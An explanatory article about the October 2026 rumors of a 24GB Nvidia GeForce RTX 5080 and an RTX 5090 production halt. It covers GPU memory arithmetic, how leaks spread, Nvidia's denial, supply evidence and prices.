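# The rumored 24GB Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 of October 2026

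## The graphics cards, chips and memory involved

The 24GB RTX 5080 is a graphics card that Nvidia never announced. Leaks in October 2026 described it as a new version of the GeForce RTX 5080, a card for gaming PCs on sale since January 2025, with 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 16. The leakers also claimed that Nvidia would stop making the GeForce RTX 5090, its fastest gaming card, which would have left the 24GB card at the top of the range. Lilly (2026) reported in *Is The GeForce RTX 5090 Really Discontinued?* that Jeff Fisher, a senior vice president at Nvidia, denied that the company had discontinued the RTX 5090, though supplies were tight. TechRadar's *'They don't want to sell you powerful cards, it's that simple'* covered a further rumor, from November, that Nvidia had also dropped the 24GB card, this time referred to as the RTX 5080 Super.

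Nvidia is an American chip designer that grew alongside PC gaming and still sells its gaming products under the GeForce brand. Data centers brought in $194 billion of its $216 billion revenue in fiscal year 2026, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), so gaming cards are the much smaller business when memory or silicon runs short.

### What a graphics card is and who builds it

A graphics card has four main parts. The processor chip, or GPU (graphics processing unit), calculates the color of every pixel on the screen many times a second by splitting the work among thousands of simple cores. The memory chips around it together make up the card's VRAM, which holds the data the processor is working on, such as the shapes and surface textures of a game scene or the numbers that make up an AI model. A circuit board holds all these chips, supplies them with power and connects them to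 the rest of the PC. The cooler, a block of metal fins with fans, takes up most of the bulk of an expensive card because the processor turns hundreds of watts into heat.

If a game or an AI model needs more VRAM than the card has, the excess goes into the PC's main memory, which the graphics processor can reach only over a far slower link. The program then slows down badly or fails to run. Owners normally cannot add VRAM later because the manufacturer solders the memory chips to the board, so anyone who wants 24GB has to buy a card made with 24GB. This is why a manufacturer can create a new product by changing only the memory.

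Other companies build most of the cards that carry Nvidia's chips. Nvidia designs the chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes them. Nvidia sells them to board partners, who design their own boards and coolers, assemble the cards and sell them under their own brands. At the launch of the current range, Nvidia (2025) listed eleven such firms, including Asus, Gigabyte, MSI and Zotac. Some of their cards run at Nvidia's standard speeds, and others are set at the factory to run faster. *Segment Information*, a chapter of Nvidia's annual filing for investors, lists board makers among its direct customers. *Business*, another chapter of that filing, describes engineers whose job is to help Nvidia's partners design, test and qualify their products. Nvidia also sells some cards of its own, the Founders Editions.

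Nvidia can end a model by no longer shipping the chip for it, and the board partners would notice well before shoppers did. But a partner that receives no chips for a month cannot tell from that alone whether Nvidia has declared the model end of life (formally decided to stop producing it) or has temporarily sent the chips elsewhere.

The arrangement also explains why the list price Nvidia recommends at launch can be a poor guide to what people pay. According to HotHardware's *Did NVIDIA Cancel Its GeForce RTX 50 Super Refresh?*, published before the January 2026 CES trade show, the higher-end RTX 50 cards were for a long time either out of stock or priced well above list.

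### The RTX 5080 and RTX 5090

Nvidia presented the GeForce RTX 50 series in Las Vegas on 6 January 2025 with four desktop cards, listed here from the top model down: the RTX 5090, 5080, 5070 Ti and 5070. Cheaper models followed later that year. In the table below, the core counts, VRAM, bus widths and power figures come from Nvidia's product pages, *GeForce RTX 5090* and *GeForce RTX 5080*. The chip names and bandwidths come from Nvidia's architecture paper for the range, and the prices from its launch announcement.

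| | GeForce RTX 5090 | GeForce RTX 5080 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | GB202 | GB203 |
| Processing cores | 21,760 | 10,752 |
| VRAM | 32GB GDDR7 | 16GB GDDR7 |
| Memory bus | 512 bits | 256 bits |
| Bandwidth | 1,792 GB/s | 960 GB/s |
| Power | 575 W | 360 W |
| List price at launch | $1,999 | $999 |

Two of the rows need a word of explanation. The memory bus is the set of data lines between the processor and the VRAM, and its width in bits is the number of those lines. Bandwidth is how much data the memory can deliver per second. It depends on the width of the bus and on how fast each line runs:

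bandwidth (GB/s) = bus width (bits) × speed of each line (gigabits per second) ÷ 8

Each of the RTX 5080's 256 memory lines runs at 30 gigabits per second, so the card reaches 256 × 30 ÷ 8 = 960 GB/s. Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. The RTX 5090's lines are slightly slower, at 28 gigabits per second, but it has twice as many, so it reaches 512 × 28 ÷ 8 = 1,792 GB/s.

The RTX 5090 has about twice as many cores as the RTX 5080, exactly twice the VRAM, and a chip about twice the size (750 square millimeters against 378). It also costs twice as much, but draws only roughly 60% more power.

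The RTX 5080 is second in the range, but its hardware is much closer to that of the third card, the RTX 5070 Ti, than to that of the first, the RTX 5090. The RTX 5070 Ti, at a list price of $749, has the same GB203 chip, the same 16GB and the same bus width, with about a sixth fewer active cores and somewhat slower memory. The RTX 5070, at $549, has a smaller chip and 12GB. News coverage of the leaks often called the top card the "flagship", a word that describes its place in the range and not its speed.

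### One chip design in several products

GB202 and GB203 are chip designs. Nvidia sells each of them in several products by switching off parts of the chip and pairing it with different amounts of memory. Switching parts off allows Nvidia to make cheaper models and to use chips with flaws. A very large chip often has a small flaw somewhere, but the manufacturer can still sell it if the flaw is in a part that the product does not need.

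GB202 is the larger design, with 92.2 billion transistors. The complete chip has 24,576 cores, of which the RTX 5090 uses 21,760. Nvidia also uses GB202 in the RTX PRO 5000 and RTX PRO 6000, according to its architecture paper for the RTX PRO line, which it sells to professionals for workstations and servers. The workstation edition of the RTX PRO 6000 has 24,064 active cores and draws 600 watts. Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell*, a technical analysis, describes that card as the largest configuration of GB202 to date and the RTX 5090 as a version with a few more units disabled.

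The bigger difference is memory. The RTX PRO 6000 has 96GB of VRAM, three times as much as the RTX 5090, with the same bus width and bandwidth. The two cards would be fairly similar for games, but the RTX PRO 6000 can hold much larger AI models.

The RTX PRO 6000 and the RTX 5090 both need a GB202 chip, so each one Nvidia uses in an RTX PRO 6000 is one it cannot sell in an RTX 5090. In *Nvidia rumoured to replace RTX 5080 with new 24GB model*, Silva reports that, according to the October leak, Nvidia would reserve GB202 for the professional line.

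The RTX 5080 already uses all 10,752 cores of the complete GB203 chip, while the RTX 5070 Ti uses a cut-down version. A better card with this chip could therefore have more memory, faster memory or a higher clock speed, but not more cores. That limit explains why rumors of an improved RTX 5080 have mostly been about VRAM.

### GDDR7, and why AI buyers want VRAM

All the cards described so far use GDDR7 memory chips. GDDR is a family of high-bandwidth memory standards for graphics processors, and the RTX 50 series introduced its seventh generation. The main change is that each line uses three voltage levels, whereas GDDR6X, the previous type on Nvidia's high-end cards, used four. Each signal carries 1.5 bits instead of 2, but the levels are easier to tell apart, so the lines can run faster. The RTX 5080's predecessor, the RTX 4080, had a bus of the same width running at 22.4 gigabits per second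 per line. It reached 717 GB/s, about a quarter less than the RTX 5080's 960 GB/s. GDDR7 chips come in 2GB and 3GB sizes, and the rumored 24GB card depended on the 3GB chips.

AI buyers want VRAM because a model runs well only if its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, fit into the card's memory. In the usual 16-bit format for published models, each parameter takes two bytes, so a billion parameters take 2GB, and running the model takes more. Nvidia gives the example of FLUX.dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs that needs over 23GB at 16 bits. Among the RTX 50 series desktop cards, only the RTX 5090 has that much, though older 24GB cards such as the RTX 3090 and RTX 4090 do too. A 24GB RTX 5080 would also have had enough. Compression reduces the need for memory somewhat, since the same model in a 4-bit format needs less than 10GB and fits on the existing RTX 5080. Buyers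 who run larger models or do not want to compress them still need the extra memory.

Gamers have less use for 24GB of memory. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's RTX 5080 SUPER*, a running summary of the rumors last updated in February 2026, expected it to make little difference in games except at the very highest screen resolutions, and to appeal more to people running language models at home. Nvidia has told investors that it expects more PC users to choose its processors for running AI on their own machines, for privacy, faster responses and cost, and that the market for workstation cards is growing among companies that keep their data on their own premises. A gaming card with a lot of VRAM is therefore likely to attract buyers who do not play games.

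### How hardware leaks travel

Nvidia keeps its plans private until launch, but it has to share some of them with other companies. Board partners need to know a new card's power draw and memory layout to design a board and cooler, and distributors need to know which products will arrive and which will stop arriving. Someone at one of these firms tells a leaker, usually a person with a pseudonymous account on X, or posts on a trade forum. Many rumors about supply start on Board Channels, a Chinese forum for the graphics card trade. A news site then reports the post, and other news sites repeat that report.

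Silva's report on the rumored card for the British site KitGuru credited the leaker MEGAsizeGPU by way of the news site Wccftech, so it was two steps from the leaker and at least three from anyone with direct knowledge. By 14 October 2026 the story had reached the Czech site Svět Androida, where Kurfürst (2026), in *RTX 5090 končí, nejvýkonnější bude RTX 5080 s 24 GB*, named the same leaker together with Benchlife, a Taiwanese hardware site. The emphasis changed between outlets: KitGuru's headline had the new card replacing the RTX 5080, while the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly halts GeForce RTX 5090 production* called it the rumored new gaming flagship, which also concerns the RTX 5090's place in the lineup. Where such articles all go back to one post, they are no stronger as evidence than that post.

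How much weight a leak deserves depends on the kind of claim. Leakers have a good record on chip design. Before the RTX 50 launch, the leaker kopite7kimi said the GB202 chip had a 512-bit bus and 24,576 cores, as TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen GeForce RTX 50 series GPU detailed* recounts, and Nvidia's architecture paper later confirmed both figures. Even so, the core count did not carry over to the RTX 5090, which has nearly 3,000 fewer because Nvidia disabled some of the chip's cores.

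Claims about what Nvidia will sell, and when, have a worse record. Leaks about an RTX 50 Super series, a mid-life refresh with about 50% more VRAM, began in April 2025 and included a 24GB RTX 5080 Super. Wccftech at first expected Nvidia to show the cards in the first half of 2026. It then moved its forecast to the second half, and by February it was relaying a report that they would not appear in 2026. Another leaker, UNIKO's Hardware, had already declared the whole series cancelled for lack of 3GB memory chips. HotHardware could not tell whether that leaker had inside knowledge or was guessing from news of rising memory prices, and thought a delay more likely than a cancellation. It also noted that Nvidia had never hinted at a Super series, so there was no official plan to check these claims against.

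Leaks about a chip's design tend to stay accurate longer than leaks about production plans, because the design is settled long before the chip goes on sale, while production plans can change with the price of memory. A leak about a production plan may be accurate on the day and wrong a month later. The claims of October 2026, that one card would end and another would replace it early in 2027, were about production plans.

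## The October 2026 reports and Nvidia's reply

### The factory notice

On 10 October 2026 a leaker who posts on X as @hongxing2020 passed on a short message and attributed it to a notification from a factory. Tom's Hardware, which printed the message the same day, could not name the factory. The message contains three claims:

- Nvidia will stop making every model of the RTX 5090, including the D models.
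- The highest GeForce card will from then on be a 24GB RTX 5080.
- The existing 16GB RTX 5080 will end.

The D models are versions of the RTX 5090 that Nvidia adapted to US export rules so it could sell them in China. *RTX 5090突然停产！英伟达新旗舰换成RTX 5080 24GB* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Ifeng (凤凰网), names the RTX 5090 D v2 as the one Nvidia would discontinue.

Nvidia could replace the 16GB RTX 5080 with a 24GB version and keep selling the RTX 5090 above it. The 24GB card would become the flagship only if Nvidia stopped selling the RTX 5090, so the flagship claim depends on the claim about the RTX 5090.

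A factory working for a board partner would notice that GB202 chips had stopped arriving, or would hear about it from its customer, but it would not normally see Nvidia's product plan. The notice could therefore accurately report what someone told a factory and still be wrong about what Nvidia had decided.

A second leaker backed part of this. Some articles call the leaker MEGAsizeGPU and others @Zed__Wang, but Silva's report for KitGuru shows that they are the same source. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA May Scrap RTX 5090 Production To Feed Surging AI Demand*, reproduced the post: "All future GB202 supplies are RTX Pro exclusive". If that is right, RTX 5090 production cannot continue, because the card needs a GB202 chip. The post does not mention either version of the RTX 5080, which uses GB203. Tom's Hardware wrote that @Zed__Wang had confirmed the report, a broader claim than the post supports.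 Silva was more careful and attributed the 24GB claim to @hongxing2020 alone.

### Flagship or replacement

Tom's Hardware and KitGuru worked from the same two posts, but Tom's Hardware mentioned a new flagship in its headline of 10 October, while KitGuru, about two days later, mentioned only a replacement for the RTX 5080. Both headlines fit the notice, in which the new card becomes the flagship and replaces the RTX 5080. But someone who saw only KitGuru's headline could take the news for a routine memory upgrade, and would have to read the article to learn that the top of the range was supposed to disappear at the same time. If Nvidia keeps the RTX 5090, Tom's Hardware's headline is wrong, but KitGuru's may still be right.

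Both outlets told readers to be careful. Tom's Hardware called the message an unverified claim and not an official announcement. Silva added that most of the many rumored updates and refreshes of Nvidia's cards during this generation had come to nothing so far. Silva's warning is more useful because it gives a rough base rate, and it applies most directly to the 24GB card, which was a rumored refresh.

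The story had also changed by 21 October. 中华网's *英伟达被传敲定RTX5090/5080停产计划 时间定在2027年1月* (2026), a China.com article relaying a report from the graphics card site VideoCardz, reports that Nvidia will end production of both the RTX 5090 and the RTX 5080 in January 2027. According to the article, the next batch of 16GB RTX 5080 cards would arrive at the end of October and last until about Thanksgiving, 26 November. It also reports that Nvidia had not yet sent its partners development material for the 24GB card, but had told them orally that it would do so soon, for a launch in the first quarter of 2027.

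This version is more detailed, and it seems to conflict with the notice of 10 October, which reads as if production had already ended. The notice may have been about chips and the later report about finished cards, which partners can go on building for some weeks after the last chips arrive. Alternatively, the plan may have changed, or one of the reports may have been wrong.

### How independent the leakers are

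The two leakers may not be independent sources. X numbers its posts by time, and judging by the post numbers in the links in Silva's article, @hongxing2020 posted at about 04:45 UTC on 10 October and MEGAsizeGPU a little under two and a half hours later, so MEGAsizeGPU could have read the notice before posting. The wording suggests some separate knowledge, since MEGAsizeGPU's post is about the allocation of a chip and the notice is about models of card. But someone who knows that the RTX 5090 uses GB202 could also have inferred the chip's allocation from the notice.

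Later coverage emphasized the number of sources. 凤凰网 attributed the report of the halt to MEGAsizeGPU and other sources. In *Je GeForce RTX 5090 mrtvá, nebo ne?*, a 19 October article for the Czech site Cnews, Olšan cited VideoCardz as saying that the news about GB202 was credible because it came from more than one source. Nobody named those sources, so an outsider cannot tell whether they had separate knowledge or had all heard the same thing from the same distributor.

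Tom's Hardware described @hongxing2020 as someone who tends to have insights into the graphics card market, and Lilly called the two leakers prominent. Both descriptions concern reputation and give no count of correct and incorrect claims, and a leaker can become prominent by posting often. Trade evidence from later in October fitted the GB202 claim rather well. For the 24GB card, one report described an oral promise to partners, and a November report then said Nvidia had dropped the card. The leakers may have had better information about chips that had stopped shipping than about a product that did not yet exist.

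The notice ends with "Please spread the word", and any trader holding RTX 5090 cards would profit if buyers believed no more were coming. Nothing shows that this was the motive, but the possibility is another reason to treat the notice with caution.

### Five things "discontinued" can mean

Reports about the RTX 5090 used several terms for its status as if they were interchangeable. Coverage by the German site Hardwareluxx, which followed each development, shows this. On 10 October, Niederste-Berg wrote in *Neue NVIDIA-Gerüchte* that the card was going "EOL", or end of life. On 17 October, Schilling (2026) reported in *GeForce RTX 5090: NVIDIA dementiert Gerüchte über Produktionsstopp* that Nvidia denied a production stop. On 26 October, Schilling reported that board partners could not place orders. These are three different conditions, and there are at least two more.

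| Condition | What it means | Who notices first |
|---|---|---|
| End of life | Nvidia has formally decided to stop producing the model | Board partners, through a notice |
| Production halt | Nobody is building new cards, for now or for good | Factories and board partners |
| Chips withheld | Nvidia does not accept orders for the chip from some or all board partners | The partners' purchasing staff |
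| Shortage | New cards arrive, but fewer than people want to buy | Shops |
| Removal from shops | A shop takes the card off its list | Shoppers |

Any of them can occur without the others. A card at the end of its life may stay on shelves for months while shops sell their remaining stock. A shop may delist a card that is still in production because the shop cannot get more. Nvidia could refuse chips to its partners and keep making its own Founders Edition. A shortage can become severe even while every factory is working, if demand grows faster than output.

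### Fisher's statement in Taipei

Nvidia replied on 16 October, when Jeff Fisher, who runs its GeForce business, spoke to reporters in Taipei after a launch party for RTX Spark, Nvidia's new PC processor. 羽神翼 (2026) reported his remarks in Chinese that evening in *NVIDIA：GeForce RTX 5090沒有停產，會繼續出貨*, on the Taiwanese site 4Gamers. According to the article, Fisher said that the supply chain was somewhat constrained but that Nvidia was doing everything it could to get products to market. He said that the RTX 5090 had other variants but had not gone out of production, and that Nvidia would keep shipping it. He also said that Nvidia would not be where it is today without GeForce.

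This statement was unconfirmed at first. On 17 October, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages* traced it to two Taiwanese outlets, 4Gamers and SJTV, and said that many sites, including Tom's Hardware, had asked Nvidia for comment without success. Toward the end of the month, Olšan wrote in *Podle Nvidie GeForce RTX 5090 není zrušená* that Nvidia had directly confirmed the quotation. There is therefore little reason to doubt that Fisher said something like this.

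His exact words are harder to establish. Most English-speaking readers read them in a translation from Chinese that UNIKO's Hardware posted on X and Lilly quoted on 19 October, in which the card "has certainly not been discontinued". The Chinese verb, 停產, literally means to stop production, so the Chinese text is closer to a denial of a production halt than of a formal end of life. Lilly went further than the quotation and wrote that Fisher had confirmed that the card has no end-of-life status and that manufacturing and shipments to partners continue. The quotation does not mention partners, and whether they were getting chips later came into dispute.

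Olšan, working from machine translations, suspected that Fisher had been talking about the GB202 chip rather than the card. He based this on the remark about "other variants", which might have meant only that Nvidia was still producing GB202 for other products. In that case, the apparent denial would have repeated the leak. Olšan acknowledged that he could not be sure, and that the vagueness might have been deliberate or a result of the translation.

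The Chinese text gives him some support. The words "the chip of" appear in brackets before the remark about variants, apparently as the reporter's clarification, and they make the chip a possible subject for the rest of the sentence. But the rest of the sentence more naturally refers to the card. Nobody had suggested that Nvidia would stop making GB202, so there was no such rumor to deny. The sentence also presents production as continuing despite the chip's other uses. That contrast makes sense if Fisher meant the card, which competes with those uses, but very little sense if he meant the chip itself. The reporter, who could see what question Fisher was answering, named the GeForce RTX 5090 in the headline and the opening sentence.

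### What board partners could order

The best evidence on chip supply appeared about ten days after the denial. Roman Hartung, a German hardware specialist who runs the YouTube channel der8auer, asked his contacts at hardware companies what they could still get. None would speak on the record. According to Olšan, they told Hartung that Nvidia had stopped taking orders for the RTX 5090 kit, which consists of a GB202 chip and 32GB of GDDR7 and is sold to card makers.

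Partners had been unable to buy the kit at times before, but they could still place back-orders, which Nvidia filled when chips became available. This time Nvidia did not accept back-orders either. It had sent no end-of-life notice, however, and the partners did not know whether or when orders would reopen.

Hartung also spoke to a company that makes graphics card coolers. Two of its customers had sharply reduced their planned orders of RTX 5090 coolers for the first quarter of 2027, and it had no orders for the second quarter. Frank Schräer, who reported the same findings for the German site Hartware on 27 October, wrote that the first-quarter orders were down compared with the third quarter of 2026.

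This is better evidence than the October posts. It comes from people who buy and sell parts for the card, it includes details that a rumor would not need, and the detail about back-orders distinguishes the situation from earlier, ordinary shortages. The cooler orders provide less independent confirmation than they may appear to, because a card maker that cannot get chips will order fewer coolers, so the two findings may well have the same cause. A lack of orders for the second quarter of 2027 is also not very surprising in October 2026.

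The number of affected partners is uncertain. Olšan refers to Hartung's contacts in the plural, while Schräer mentions at least one manufacturer and leaves open whether the others were affected too. Schräer also points out that the findings do not prove that production stopped completely. The cooler supplier thought that Nvidia might have cut off only some card makers. Olšan considers whether Nvidia was keeping the remaining chips for its own Founders Edition, but notes that this fits badly with the card's absence from Nvidia's shop.

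### Shops and prices

By mid-October, Nvidia's online store listed only the RTX 5080 and the cards below it, and the American chain Micro Center had also dropped the RTX 5090. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Nvidia cáfolta az RTX 5090 leállítását* (2026), a Hungarian report from 18 October, adds that the card had returned to Nvidia's product page at its list price of $1,999, although customers could not order it from the company's shop. The card's absence from these shops was one of the more striking signs of trouble, but its return to the product page suggests that Nvidia had not retired it.

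Olšan found that Alza, the largest Czech online electronics shop, had moved its RTX 5090 cards to its archive with the label "sale ended" and had only one refurbished card still on offer. Other Czech shops had some in stock. The label describes Alza's own plans, however, and Alza would have had reason to use it whether Nvidia had discontinued the card or only stopped delivering it.

In October, journalists recorded prices far above list. The last column compares dollar prices with $1,999 and euro prices with €2,099, the European list price that 凤凰网 gives. The Czech multiple comes from Olšan.

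| Reported by | Date | Where | Price | Multiple of list price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 凤凰网 | 10 October | Germany, average | over €6,000 | 2.9 |
| Lilly | 10 October | Best Buy, US | $8,045 to over $9,000 | 4.0 to 4.5 |
| Silva | about 12 October | not specified | over $6,000 | 3.0 |
| Tom's Hardware | 17 October | Amazon | $8,500 | 4.3 |
| HardverFokusz.hu | 18 October | Europe, highest | €7,000 | 3.3 |
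| Olšan | 19 October | Czech shops, lowest | 175,000 koruna | 3 |

Most of these are asking prices for the remaining stock. At Best Buy, Lilly found four models in stock, while the Founders Edition and nearly every other partner model were sold out. The market price may have been lower, since 凤凰网 put it at about $5,000 on the same day.

These prices are strong evidence of a shortage but weak evidence of a production halt, since strong demand or a rumor of a halt would also push prices up. The shortage also began before the leak. According to 凤凰网, shops in Japan ran out completely in September and kept running out afterwards, and by 10 October the models in stock cost as much as 1.2 million yen. Silva attributes the high prices to the cost of memory and demand from AI buyers, both of which were affecting prices long before anyone posted a factory notice.

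One set of European prices appears to contradict all this. A strip of prices above Le Comptoir du Hardware's *GeForce RTX 5090 en fin de vie* (2026), a French article dated 13 October, lists 42 RTX 5090 models in stock, from €2,422.78 to €4,301.97. If those were October prices, the cheapest card would have cost only 15% more than the European list price, while German shops were asking €6,000.

The article is dated, but the strip comes from a price comparison service and has no date of its own. Its other entries look old. The RTX 5070 Ti starts at €797, with 68 models in stock. Without the 20% sales tax included in French prices, that is about €664, roughly the card's American list price of $749, which excludes tax. By contrast, HardverFokusz.hu ran a headline on 8 October about drastic price rises for graphics cards in Germany. The French figures most likely date from an earlier month, when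 prices were lower, so they don't show that the RTX 5090 was easy to find in October.

### What the denial rules out

Fisher was probably speaking about the card, and if so, his statement rules out an end of life as of 16 October. The partners' accounts agree with him, since none of Hartung's contacts had received a notice. Fisher's statement does not rule out a later end of life. The report that Nvidia would stop the RTX 5090 in January 2027 came out five days after the denial, and an executive can truthfully say in October that a card with three months left is still in production. Fisher's promise to keep shipping counts against such a plan, but he put no date on it.

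Whether Nvidia's reply rules out a production halt is less clear. Taken literally, the Chinese wording means only that production had not stopped completely. Output could still have been much lower, lines at particular board partners could have been idle, or a halt could have begun after Fisher spoke. Nvidia could also have kept its promise for a while with cards and kits it had already made.

Despite the denial, Nvidia could still have been withholding chips from board partners, the possibility with the strongest evidence. If Nvidia supplied a few favored partners and refused orders from the rest, the card would still be in production and Fisher's statement would still be true. His statement is harder to reconcile with MEGAsizeGPU's stronger claim that all future GB202 chips would go to RTX PRO cards. They could both be true only if "keep shipping" meant selling the remaining stock.

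Fisher more or less conceded the shortage when he described supply as constrained. In the remarks 4Gamers published, he did not address the removal from shops, and most decisions to remove products were not Nvidia's to make.

Olšan suspects that Nvidia avoided officially cancelling the card but released no chips for it, which had the same result as a cancellation. He is right as far as anyone trying to buy an RTX 5090 that autumn was concerned, but Nvidia can resume supplying chips more easily than it can reverse a cancellation. In his earlier article, Olšan noted that card makers already have their circuit boards and coolers designed and could resume production if Nvidia gave them chips again, which might happen in six months, in a year or never.

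Fisher's published remarks do not mention the RTX 5080. If the RTX 5090 stayed in the range, a 24GB RTX 5080 would not be the flagship, but it could still have replaced the 16GB model. Nvidia had neither confirmed nor denied that part of the notice.

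## How a 16GB card becomes a 24GB card

Nvidia could turn the RTX 5080 into a 24GB card by swapping its 2GB memory chips for 3GB ones (Lilly, 2026, *Goodbye, 24GB RTX 5080?*). The processor and the number of chips would stay the same.

### Capacity

The processor reaches its VRAM through memory controllers, circuits that each drive 32 lines of the memory bus. One GDDR7 chip normally connects to each controller, so the width of the bus determines how many chips a card has:

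number of chips = bus width (bits) ÷ 32

VRAM (GB) = number of chips × size of each chip (GB)

Nvidia's architecture paper lists eight memory controllers for GB203, the RTX 5080's GPU, and sixteen for GB202, the RTX 5090's. Each 32-bit controller connects to one memory chip, so the RTX 5080's 256-bit bus has eight chips. They provide 16GB at 2GB each, or 24GB at 3GB each. The RTX 5090's 512-bit bus has sixteen chips, which provide 32GB at 2GB each. With 3GB chips it would have 48GB, an upgrade that Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* described as possible later in the card's life.

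The table below applies the same arithmetic to three cards. The last two columns cover boards with memory chips on both sides, a design explained later.

| Card | Bus | Chips on one side | 2GB chips | 3GB chips | 2GB chips, both sides | 3GB chips, both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 | 192 bits | 6 | 12GB | 18GB | 24GB | 36GB |
| RTX 5080 | 256 bits | 8 | 16GB | 24GB | 32GB | 48GB |
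| RTX 5090 | 512 bits | 16 | 32GB | 48GB | 64GB | 96GB |

A 20GB RTX 5080 would need a mix of 2GB and 3GB chips, and its last 4GB would sit on half of the chips and be half as fast as the rest. A leak about a 20GB card would therefore look doubtful. A 24GB card avoids this problem by using 3GB chips throughout, but that does little to support the October leak, because anyone who knows that 3GB chips exist can work out the same figure.

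### Bandwidth

Larger memory chips do not increase bandwidth, which depends on the width of the bus and the speed of each data line. A 3GB chip has the same 32 data lines as a 2GB chip, so if the lines still run at 30 gigabits per second, the 24GB card would have the same 960 GB/s of bandwidth as the 16GB card. Reading all of its memory once would take 25 milliseconds instead of 17.

One example already on sale is the laptop RTX 5070, which Nvidia's *GeForce RTX* page lists with either 8GB or 12GB. Both versions have a bandwidth of 384 GB/s. The card has a 128-bit bus and so four chips, which are 2GB each in the 8GB version and 3GB each in the 12GB version. The rumored RTX 5070 Super would also use 3GB chips. According to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #GB205*, the leaker kopite7kimi expected it to have six of them, for 18GB of VRAM, with bandwidth unchanged at 672 GB/s.

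### The rumored RTX 5080 Super

The RTX 5080 Super was supposed to have faster memory chips as well as larger ones. Wccftech listed its memory at 32 gigabits per second per line. Across 256 lines, that gives 256 × 32 ÷ 8 = 1,024 GB/s, about 7% more than the RTX 5080. The October leakers gave far less detail about the 24GB RTX 5080.

| | RTX 5080 | RTX 5080 Super (rumored) | 24GB RTX 5080 (October leaks) |
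|---|---|---|---|
| Processing cores | 10,752 | 10,752 | not given |
| VRAM | 16GB | 24GB | 24GB |
| Speed of each line | 30 Gbit/s | 32 Gbit/s | not given |
| Bandwidth | 960 GB/s | 1,024 GB/s | not given |
| Power | 360 W | 415 W | not given |

The power figure for the Super comes from HotHardware, while Wccftech wrote only that the card would draw more than 400 watts. An extra 55 watts is a lot for a card with the same number of cores, and slightly faster memory probably would not account for all of it. A higher clock speed is the most likely explanation. Wccftech lists a higher clock speed as a rumor in its specification table, but writes in its article that nothing is known about clock speeds.

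The factory notice, as Tom's Hardware printed it, gives only the new card's memory capacity. Silva adds that the card would use 3GB chips, but the capacity already implies that. The 24GB RTX 5080 could therefore have been the old RTX 5080 with larger chips, or the RTX 5080 Super under another name.

A plain swap of memory chips might have let board partners keep their existing boards and coolers, whereas the 415-watt Super would have needed a stronger power supply on the board and probably a bigger cooler. The Super would have been a little faster than the 16GB card in everything, while the plain version would have been faster only in programs that need more than 16GB.

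### A 24GB card that already exists

The laptop RTX 5090, which Nvidia has sold since 2025, appears to use the GB203 chip. Its hardware is much less powerful than the desktop RTX 5090's. Nvidia lists it with 24GB of GDDR7 memory, a 256-bit bus, 10,496 cores and a power limit between 95 and 150 watts.

Nvidia does not name the chip in that specification, but the figures fit GB203, which has a 256-bit bus and 10,752 cores. GB205, the next chip down, has at most 6,400 cores. GB202 has enough cores, but it is twice the size of GB203, and Nvidia would have to switch off half its memory bus and more than half its cores. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia introduces RTX 5090, RTX 5080, and RTX 5070 laptop GPUs* also noted that the core count is close to the desktop RTX 5080's.

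StorageReview's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Mobile Review* shows 3GB Samsung memory chips soldered around the processor in an opened Razer Blade 16 laptop. A 24GB RTX 5080 would therefore have needed no new chip or untried type of memory, and there is little reason to think the design was the obstacle.

The laptop card leaves open how fast the memory in a 24GB RTX 5080 would have run. Its bandwidth is 896 GB/s, so each memory line runs at 28 gigabits per second, compared with 30 on the desktop RTX 5080. The RTX PRO 6000's memory also runs at 28, according to Chips and Cheese. With 3GB chips of that speed, a 24GB RTX 5080 would have had more memory than the 16GB version but about 7% less bandwidth.

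### Chips on both sides of the board

A manufacturer can also add memory by putting a second set of chips on the back of the board, which is called clamshell mode. Two chips then share each controller, and each chip uses 16 of its 32 lines. This doubles the capacity without changing the bandwidth. An RTX 5080 built this way would have 32GB of VRAM from sixteen 2GB chips and wouldn't need 3GB chips.

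The RTX PRO 6000, which has the RTX 5090's bandwidth but three times its memory, appears to be built this way. It has 96GB across sixteen controllers, or 6GB each, which implies two 3GB chips per controller. Its power limit is only 25 watts higher than the RTX 5090's, even though more of its cores are active, so the extra memory chips do not seem to need much power.

The drawbacks are mostly in manufacturing. The card needs twice as many memory chips, a redesigned board with wiring and space for the extra chips on the back, and a way to cool that side, which normally has only a metal plate or nothing at all.

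Memory prices could still have favored this design. Tom's Hardware's "Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs are reportedly ready, but stuck in limbo" put the price of a 3GB chip at two to three times that of a 2GB chip. At that ratio, sixteen 2GB chips would cost the same as eight 3GB chips or up to a third less, and the card would have 32GB instead of 24GB. But each card would use more memory during a shortage, and an RTX 5080 with as much VRAM as the RTX 5090 might take sales from Nvidia's more expensive cards.

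An earlier rumor concerned a 32GB RTX 5080. TechRadar's *There's still no sign of the Nvidia RTX 5080 32GB despite rumors*, published shortly before CES 2026, relayed a claim by UNIKO's Hardware that Nvidia had planned such a card for cloud gaming services. The card's firmware, the built-in software that starts it, had supposedly leaked, but it apparently lacked Nvidia's digital signature, and a PC with the card in it would not start.

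The same article mentions modified RTX 4080 cards on sale in China with 32GB, twice the normal amount, so workshops there can evidently do the soldering. If the claim about the signature is right, though, soldering is not enough for the RTX 5080, and a board partner with 3GB chips would still have needed firmware from Nvidia to launch a 24GB version.

### What 8GB more does for games

More VRAM makes a game run faster only if the game was short of VRAM before. Most of the memory holds textures, 3D models, and the intermediate images the card uses to build each frame. If all of this fits in 16GB, the other 8GB stays empty and the frame rate doesn't change.

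When a game's data does not fit in VRAM, the card has to fetch the rest from the PC's main memory over a much slower link. The RTX 5080 uses sixteen lanes of PCI Express 5.0, which carry about 63 GB/s in each direction, roughly a fifteenth of the VRAM's bandwidth. At 60 frames per second, the VRAM can deliver up to 16GB during one frame and the link only about 1GB. If a game needs more than that from main memory in a single frame, the frame is late and the player sees a stutter. Many games avoid this by loading blurrier textures.

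The extra 8GB would hold about 350 detailed textures of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels, along with the smaller copies that games use for distant objects. In a common compressed format, each texture takes about 17 megabytes, or 22 with those copies.

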